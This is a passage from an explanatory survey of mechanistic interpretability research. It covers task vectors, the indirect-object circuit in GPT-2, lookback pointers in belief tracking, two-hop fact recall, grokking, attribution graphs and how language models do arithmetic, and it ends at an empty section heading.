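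Deleting the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. In Pythia-410M, on one family of rules, deleting the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.25, and deleting the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Deleting both groups left the advantage almost unchanged, so a small effect from removing a group of heads is weak evidence that the heads do little.

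A head's role depends on the task. When Wang deleted the same group of Pythia-410M cancellers on an antonym task, the correct answer's score fell by 1.56, so the group was helping on that task.

Before any deletion, these models were only 55–61% accurate on the number tasks, which had two possible answers. The cancellers may behave differently in a model that has clearly worked out the rule. Replacing the cancellers' outputs with their averages, instead of zero, changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +7.4 points. Wang also selected the heads with a different test from Todd and colleagues' method, so it is unclear how many would count as FV heads by the usual definition.

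### What a single vector cannot express

If a task vector is a weighted sum of examples, inserting it may be like giving the model a single blended example. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, derived a limit from this idea. They analysed linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax. Given examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a question x, one layer of it can make a prediction proportional to

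Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A task vector with weights βᵢ replaces the examples with the single pair x̄ = Σ βᵢxᵢ and ȳ = Σ βᵢyᵢ, so the prediction becomes

ȳ (x̄ · x)

The prediction always lies along ȳ, and the question affects only its size and sign, so the vector can express only rank-one mappings.

Such a mapping W cannot, in general, swap two different items. If Wx = y and Wy = x, then x and y must lie on the same line, so x = cy for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives y = cx = c²y, so c is 1 or −1. W can therefore swap an item only with itself or with its exact opposite.

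Dong and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama-7B by mixing a task with its reverse. A prompt might contain "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the answer is "d". These are the accuracies with ten examples and with a task vector extracted from ten examples:

| Task | One direction, examples | One direction, vector | Both directions, examples | Both directions, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
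| Present and "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| English and Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |
| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

For upper and lower case, the vector usually produced the right letter but not reliably in the right case. It did well on the two exceptions the theory allows, scoring 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, compared with 100% and 83% with the examples.

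The case result is strong evidence of a real limitation, because the model never failed with the full prompt. The explanation is less certain. Taken literally, the formula would also rule out naming capitals, since the answers for France and Japan would lie along the same line, but Hendel and colleagues' vectors handled capitals well. Unlike linear attention, a real model has later MLP layers that can supply a different stored answer for each country. The vectors may fail on mixed tasks because they blend two operations without a rule for choosing between them.

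Dong and colleagues tried to overcome the limit by inserting a different task vector at each arrow of a few-shot prompt. With four examples in the prompt, Llama-13B's accuracy on the mixed tasks was 67.2% without a vector, 70.4% with one at the final arrow and 72.5% with one at every arrow.

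## Circuits that pick the right item from the text

Many tasks require a model to find one particular word in the prompt and ignore similar ones. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of how a model does this. It examines how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

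### From the repeated name to the answer

A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out something close to this. In order of depth, with layers numbered from 0 to 11, they are:

| Heads | Number | Layers | Attend from | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
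| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0, 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signal the repetition |
| Previous-token | 2 | 2, 4 | "went" | first "John" | Record which word came before |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | second "John" | "went" | Signal the repetition |
| Inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | final "to" | second "John" | Steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | 9, 10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
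| Negative name-mover | 2 | 10, 11 | final "to" | names | Lower the score of the attended name |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | 9–11 | final "to" | mostly names | Replace missing name-movers |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This is a form of activation patching in which a head's patched output can affect only one destination, such as the logits or another head's queries, while every other head keeps its original output. Ordinary patching would also have included the head's indirect effects through other heads. The patched outputs came from a run on the same sentence with three unrelated names.

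The induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went" as usual. Unusually, their output matters here because later heads use it as a sign that "John" has occurred before, and where, rather than because it raises the score for "went".

The inhibition heads pass this information into the queries of the name-movers, which place 59% of their attention on "Mary". To check that the name-movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

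The inhibition heads could identify John by name or by position. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping "Mary" and the first "John", for example, reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name the same. These are the resulting logit differences between the correct and the repeated name:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
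|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If p and t are 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 0 for a random name, the table roughly follows

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. Adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference, so the position signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of John.

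The negative name-movers make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the model's loss when it would otherwise be confidently wrong. The researchers found the backup heads when they removed all three name-movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like name-movers before the removal, but others attended equally to both names or attended more to "John". The backup heads may result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, but the researchers did not test this.

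The circuit leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for testing a hypothesis about which heads form a circuit. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences that contain three different names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

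Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The measured gap was 0.46, which means that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful. But after deleting that one, the model still works and the proposed circuit has nothing left. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to the removal of any set of heads K from the circuit:

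|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

Minimality requires every head v to matter in some situation. For each v, there should be a set K of other heads for which this difference is large:

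|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head passed, but the threshold was low. The smallest effect was about 1% of the original logit difference.

The completeness test was useful because faithfulness could not separate good circuits from worse ones. A circuit with only 13 of the heads was about as faithful as the full one, but it failed when whole classes of heads were removed. Average faithfulness is also a poor measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the 26 heads reproduce nearly all of the model's correct choices but only about 15% of its errors. Restoring some of the omitted heads raised the share of errors reproduced to 75%.

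### When both names occur twice

The simple procedure fails if the text also repeats "Mary", because no unrepeated name remains. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" again instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This weakness could be predicted from the circuit, but the model still chose the right name most of the time.

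Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on similar prompts:

| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain because of how the test works. The circuit has a route from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but no such route from the other names, so averaging out everything else removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated. The inhibition heads then receive only the helpful signal that "John" is repeated.

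When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads with 10 or 20 additional connections, which carry the repetition of "Mary". These circuits achieved 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. The heads therefore generalise better than the three-step description of what they do.

### The same heads in a task about colours

If every task had its own circuit, a catalogue of circuits would be as hard to understand as the model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues first confirmed that the indirect-object circuit exists in much the same form in GPT-2 Medium, then looked for it in a second task. The prompt for that task contains one worked example, then a description of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then a question about the pencil's colour.

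The model again detects a repeated word, here "pencil", and mover heads again copy a word to the output. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover appeared only in the name task. Three "content gatherer" heads appeared only in the colour task, where they bring information about the requested object to the final position. Blocking their access to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about what random choice among the three colours would give.

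The overlap depends on the threshold for counting a head as important and on which tasks are compared. For example, the heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose a year later than one in the prompt include almost none from the indirect-object circuit.

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. Merullo and colleagues repaired this by forcing the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention between the two wrong colours:

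| Repaired heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong, so the gain does not mean that the model could have identified them itself. The gain from the negative mover is unsurprising, since that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The result of repairing the inhibition heads is more informative. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed roughly three times as much directly to the correct answer. This is the effect expected from the name circuit, and it suggests that inhibition and copying form a reusable unit.

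Timing may explain why the model does not use this unit properly by itself. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, so the identity of the requested object may arrive too late.

### Lookbacks: a reference in two places

In the name circuit, the early heads pass on both the word "John" and its location. Programmers call a stored location a pointer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports a more elaborate use of pointers in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model several hundred times the size of GPT-2 small.

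In each story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a container holds. If it is about Carla's belief about the cup, the answer is "coffee". If it is about Bob's, the answer is "unknown" unless the story states that he can observe Carla.

A lookback starts when attention copies a reference to an item into two positions. One copy, the address, sits beside the payload, which is content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the model will need that content. An attention head there forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, so it attends to the matching address and retrieves the payload beside it. An induction head is simpler because the current token supplies the query, so only one copy has to move.

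The references in these stories are ordering IDs, which mark each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. To answer what Carla believes is in the cup, the model goes through these steps:

1. It marks Bob, the bottle and beer as first, and Carla, the cup and coffee as second.
2. It copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee". They form an address there, and the payload is the ID "second drink".
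3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their IDs to the final position as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee" and fetches "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
5. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself and fetches the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

Prakash and colleagues tested each step by exchanging vectors between 80 pairs of stories. In one experiment, the other story mentioned Carla and her cup first and used different drinks, so its correct answer was "tea". They moved the vector at the final position from that story into the original one. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was not the correct answer to either prompt. The vector at those layers must have represented something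 like "the first drink", which was beer in the original story.

Another experiment showed that the reference exists in two copies, the address and the pointer. Swapping the IDs at the characters and containers had little effect, because both copies changed and still matched. When the researchers made the same swap but held the vectors at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model chose the other drink. The swap had this effect in layers 20 to 34.

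A third lookback seems to handle sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Prakash and colleagues took a story in which Bob could not see Carla and replaced some of its vectors with those from a story in which he could. Replacing the vectors at the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink, as did replacing those at the question after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced. This would be expected if an address in one place has to match a pointer in the other. The payload is less certain, but it is probably the ordering ID of the character Bob observes.

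The experiments gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Preliminary evidence from BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs, suggests that Llama-3-70B again used a pointer and then fetched the answer, at similar depths, but stored the pointer in different directions of the residual stream.

### Longer lists and other prompts

The name circuit and the lookbacks both form a pointer early and fetch the word later. Unlike the pointers in the lookbacks, the one in the name circuit marks a word to avoid. Prakash and colleagues suggest that forming pointers first is useful because the model processes a story before it reaches the question, and storing addresses beside the content lets it avoid preparing for every possible question.

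An ordering ID works well with two items but not with many. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". They found three kinds of pointer. To separate them, they took the vector at the final position from a prompt in which Ann came second and loved pie, with the question "What does Ann love?", and inserted it into a run on the list above:

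| Pointer | What it identifies | Answer after the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The group that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |

To check that the reflexive pointer was not simply the answer, the researchers used a prompt in which Ann loved cod, a word missing from the list. The vector did not make the model say "cod" when they inserted it just before the layer where the model fetches its answer, but it did when they inserted it one layer later. The earlier vector was therefore a pointer, and it failed because the list had no "cod" to point to.

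With 20 groups, the positional pointer worked well at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers in Gemma-2 2B, and many others came from neighbouring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the score of the item in group i as

Yᵢ = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three pointers select, and each w is a fitted weight. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, and its width σ is greatest for the middle groups. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation in it holds and 0 otherwise. On a scale where 1 means the formula's probabilities are identical to the model's, this formula scored 0.95 for Gemma-2 2B. An exact positional pointer alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability.

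The formula still described the model fairly well when unrelated sentences separated the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of unrelated text, the lexical pointer weakened, and the positional pointer became almost useless for groups in the first half of the list, except the first group. This may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts. The filler made the prompts longer and less uniform, but the facts still followed a template.

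The indirect-object circuit also varies between prompts more than a single diagram can show. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over many. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended more on the wording. When the researchers translated the task, the same components were often involved, but the signals between them were often specific to the language.

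In newer models, the task of moving the name may also be spread over more heads. *Test, then Route* (2026) ranked the name-moving heads in Gemma-3-4B and found that the strongest restored only 27% of the difference between the two names. Three of the top ten did not tend to copy the word they attended to.

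## Chained facts and arithmetic within a forward pass

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a model can combine two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so unless the model has memorised the combination, it has to identify the state and look up its capital in a single forward pass, which is one run through the layers to produce the next token. Each layer runs only once per pass, so the model must identify Texas before it reaches the layer that supplies Austin. If the weights that connect Texas to Austin are in layer 10 but Texas appears in the residual stream only after layer 15, the lookup fails even though the model has stored both facts.

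Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Texas the bridge entity.

### Finding the bridge and using it

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested the two hops separately in LLaMA 2 models of three sizes. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

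The experiment tested whether the model finds the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder. It applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" to read the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", then checked whether this probability was higher than in a prompt about another song, such as "Thriller".

To test whether the model uses the bridge, they shifted the same vector slightly in the direction that most increased the probability of "Stevie". If later layers use this information, the model's prediction should move closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With p₂ for the next-token probabilities on the two-hop prompt and p₁ for those on the simpler prompt, they measured

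consistency = −½ [H(p₂, p₁) + H(p₁, p₂)]

where H is the cross-entropy, which is high when one distribution gives little probability to tokens that the other favours. These are the shares of prompts that passed each test at the best layer:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right song raises recall of the bridge | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Higher recall raises consistency | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

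The larger models were better at finding the bridge but no better at using it. These results are averages, and they varied widely by type of question. Among prompts asking for the president of the country with a certain national anthem, at least 92% passed the first test and at least 82% passed the second at every model size.

Both tests measure only the direction of a change, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one. They also cover only one route through one layer at a time, and the model may combine the facts in other ways.

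A model may answer correctly without using the bridge. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The training data may often mention her alongside the United States, so the model could answer without working out the year. Their dataset leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

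### Finding the bridge too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each hop happens, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To exclude some shortcuts, they removed questions that the model could still answer without "Imagine" or without "the performer of". To read a vector, they inserted it into another prompt that led the model to describe an entity, and checked whether the model wrote "John Lennon" or "Yoko Ono". This method can recover a name that the logit lens misses in early layers.

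The table gives the average layer at which each name first became readable on questions the model answered correctly:

| Model | Layers | Lennon at "Imagine" | Lennon at "is" | Ono at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
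| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, Lennon became readable at "Imagine" before Ono became readable at the final position, as the ordering constraint requires. But in three of the six models, Ono became readable at the final position before Lennon did, so those models may not work by copying Lennon's name to that position and looking up the spouse there. The evidence is weak, because each average covers only the questions where the name was readable, and those questions differ from column to column. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) directly examines whether the layers follow the order of the hops in questions with two, three and four hops.

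Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong although it answered each half correctly on its own. They proposed that the model identifies the bridge entity, such as Lennon, too late, after the layers that could supply his spouse. The timing alone gives this idea mixed support. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable three layers later on failed questions than on successful ones. In LLaMA 2 7B the delay was only 0.2 layers, and in two other models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

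Their main test, back-patching, makes a result computed in a late layer available to earlier layers. They saved the vector at one position after a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the vector back at the same position in an earlier layer. The layers in between then processed it a second time. Depending on the model and position, this corrected 32–66% of the failed questions.

These figures measure the best possible outcome, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 40 layers has 780 such pairs, and some could succeed by disturbing the computation in a way that happens to help. It is more convincing that back-patching at the final position worked best from late layers to early ones, where the model gains the most additional computation. The results support the idea that some failures come from a shortage of suitable layers,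 but they don't show how many.

### Storing a fact twice

Training a model on invented facts lets researchers control which combinations of facts it sees. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on a random network of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts. The training data included every fact on its own and many two-hop combinations, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a combination.

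After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned the training data almost perfectly, but it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new combinations of facts from the 95%. With about 50 times as much training, it reached nearly 100%. Improvement this long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. On combinations of facts from the remaining 5%, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

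The logit lens and activation patching showed that layers up to the fifth find the bridge from the first entity and relation, while keeping the second relation available at its own position. The layers above then look up the answer. A fact that can serve in both hops therefore has to be stored twice, in the lower layers and in the upper ones. The model didn't learn to store the 5% in the upper layers because those facts never occurred as a second hop in training. It still found the bridge for them, but the second lookup failed.

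The same circuit may explain why the model eventually stopped memorising. In one experiment, the training data included about 274,000 combinations, or 7.2 for each fact used in them. Memorising these along with the 40,000 single facts would take about 314,000 entries, while storing each single fact twice takes at most 80,000. Wang and colleagues argue that training gradually favours the solution that stores fewer entries, partly because weight decay penalises large weights. Consistent with this, the model generalised sooner when the training data contained more combinations per fact.

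The model doesn't need to store a fact twice to say which of two people is younger, because it can look up both ages in the same lower layers and compare them later. On this task, the model also generalised to facts it had seen only on their own. For chained facts, Wang and colleagues improved generalisation by sharing weights between layers, which lets the second hop use the facts stored for the first. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise attributes second-hop failures to a mismatch between the layers where a representation forms and the layers that use it for reasoning.

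### Attribution graphs

Back-patching changes a whole vector, so it does not identify the individual steps in a large model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs for this purpose, extending Dunefsky and colleagues' work on transcoders. They replace all of a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream that layer l reads, the features' activations aₗ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷₗ are

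aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ, summed over layers k ≤ l

The matrix E defines what the features read and D what they write, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

The replacement model only approximates the original. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The tests used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions.

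To study a particular prompt, the researchers fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values and add error terms, eₗ = yₗ − ŷₗ, where yₗ is the real MLP output and ŷₗ is the features' reconstruction of it. For example, if an MLP layer adds (3, −1, 0) and the features reconstruct (2.5, −1, 0), the error term is (0.5, 0, 0). The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model, but because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the features capture the model's mechanism.

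The attribution graph then shows how active features affect one another and the output. Connection strengths are calculated as for ordinary transcoders. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, and the researchers group the remaining features by hand.

The graph doesn't show where an error term came from. It shows what an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did, so it leaves out the QK circuits essential to induction. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes.

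### From Dallas to Austin, by two routes

Lindsey and colleagues found that, on the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In parallel, the word "capital" activates features that raise the scores of capital names in general. Together, the two sets of features raise the score of "Austin".

To test the graph, they changed the features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. They also suppressed the Texas features and added features from similar prompts about other places:

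| Features added in place of Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These results are good evidence that the model looks up a capital from an intermediate representation of the place. Interventions had to be stronger for places that are not US states, so this part of the computation may be less suited to them.

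The graph also directly connects the Dallas features to features that favour "Austin". The model therefore combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut, perhaps because texts about Texas often mention both cities. The interventions don't measure how much each route normally contributes, because they set the Texas features to −2 times their original activation and add the new features at more than their normal strength, which could easily overwhelm the shortcut.

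### Addition as rotation

Arithmetic is a clearer test of whether a model has learned a general procedure, because researchers can check every possible input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model first memorised the training pairs and then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, generalised to nearly all the others.

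The model adds numbers by adding angles. The method is easier to follow modulo 5, where 3 + 4 = 2. Each number corresponds to a multiple of 72°, a fifth of a circle, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. Their sum is 504°, and subtracting a full circle leaves 144°, the angle for 2.

The model stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. With w for the basic angle (here 72°), it combines them using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

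sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 3 and 4, the first line gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°. The unembedding then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest when c is the correct remainder. Other frequencies use multiples of w, and their scores add up:

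| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 (72°) | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 (144°) | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency would separate the 113 possible answers poorly, since the best wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The trained model used five frequencies. Each gives the correct answer its highest score, but their scores for the wrong answers tend to differ.

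The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete. The embedding had significant strength at only six frequencies, and later components used five of them. When the MLP activations were projected onto the directions that the output uses, the predicted sines and cosines explained more than 90% of the variance. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

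Even on this task, the algorithm depends on the training settings, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in reviewing earlier work. An algorithm can also be hard to recognise in the wrong coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that models trained to multiply modulo a prime convert multiplication to addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. These models seemed to use every frequency, but in coordinates based on the exponents they use only a few, as in modular addition.

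### Addition and subtraction with many narrow rules

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text and seem to use a less uniform method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, including Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where middle and upper MLP layers produce the answer. A linear probe could read the answer at that position from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

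About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation. Many respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to one of the inputs and pass on information that later layers use.

Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours those ending in 8, and a third favours those from 140 to 160. Only 158 satisfies all three, so no neuron that follows one of these rules needs to compute it. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a bag of heuristics. They classified 91% of the most important neurons under at least one heuristic, counting a match when the neuron's prompts and the heuristic's overlapped by more than 60%, and concluded that the combination explains most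 of the models' accuracy.

Attribution graphs show that Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly divides the work of adding 36 and 59 among several parallel paths. In one path, which uses only the last digits, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates that the sum is near 92. Together they favour 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

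The intermediate step, a small lookup table, is necessary because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Suppose a feature tried to detect sums of 5 directly, and write s(a, b) for its input before the threshold. Then

s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both activate the feature, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must activate it too, although neither equals 5. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then combining the detectors.

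Ameisen and colleagues tested the last-digit path by suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. The graph describes the main structure of the computation but isn't a reliable way to predict the result of every change.

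The lookup features are more general than "bag of heuristics" might suggest. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model gets the year, 1995, by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

### Telling the two methods apart

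Periodic activity is weak evidence for rotation, since a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 also repeats every ten numbers. Removing specific frequencies or neurons is more informative. In Nanda and colleagues' model, every answer depends on the same few frequencies, so removing them damages addition on all problems. If a model relies on narrow rules, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly affect the problems that rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues tested this prediction by ablating the neurons for each heuristic and comparing the effect on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic with the effect on 100 that did not.

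Replacing part of the computation with the proposed formula is a stricter test. The cosine formula passed it in Nanda and colleagues' model, where loss on new problems fell when the formula supplied the logits. On unfamiliar inputs, rotation should work for every pair of numbers once the model has learned the right angles, while a collection of rules should fail where too few apply or where they boost the wrong number.

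The findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models are so different. An estimate of the sum's size helps with ordinary addition but is useless for modular addition, which has no large or small answers. A large model could also use periodic features for the last digits and range features for the size.

### Searching a tree, layer by layer

Some problems need many more than two steps. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a goal. The prompt lists the tree's connections in random order. The model has only 1.2 million parameters and one attention head per layer, and it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

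The model works backwards from the goal. Suppose the connections are A→B, A→C, C→D and C→E, and the goal is E. If the model started at A, it would have to choose between B and C. Working backwards avoids this choice because no node has more than one parent, so the path from E leads to C and then to A. Each layer can take one more step towards the root, A.

This limits the search to L − 1 connections in a model with L layers, or five in this one. On longer paths, the model also works backwards from other nodes at the same time. The resulting path segments can help it choose the next step even when the chain from the goal is too short.

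### Writing the steps out

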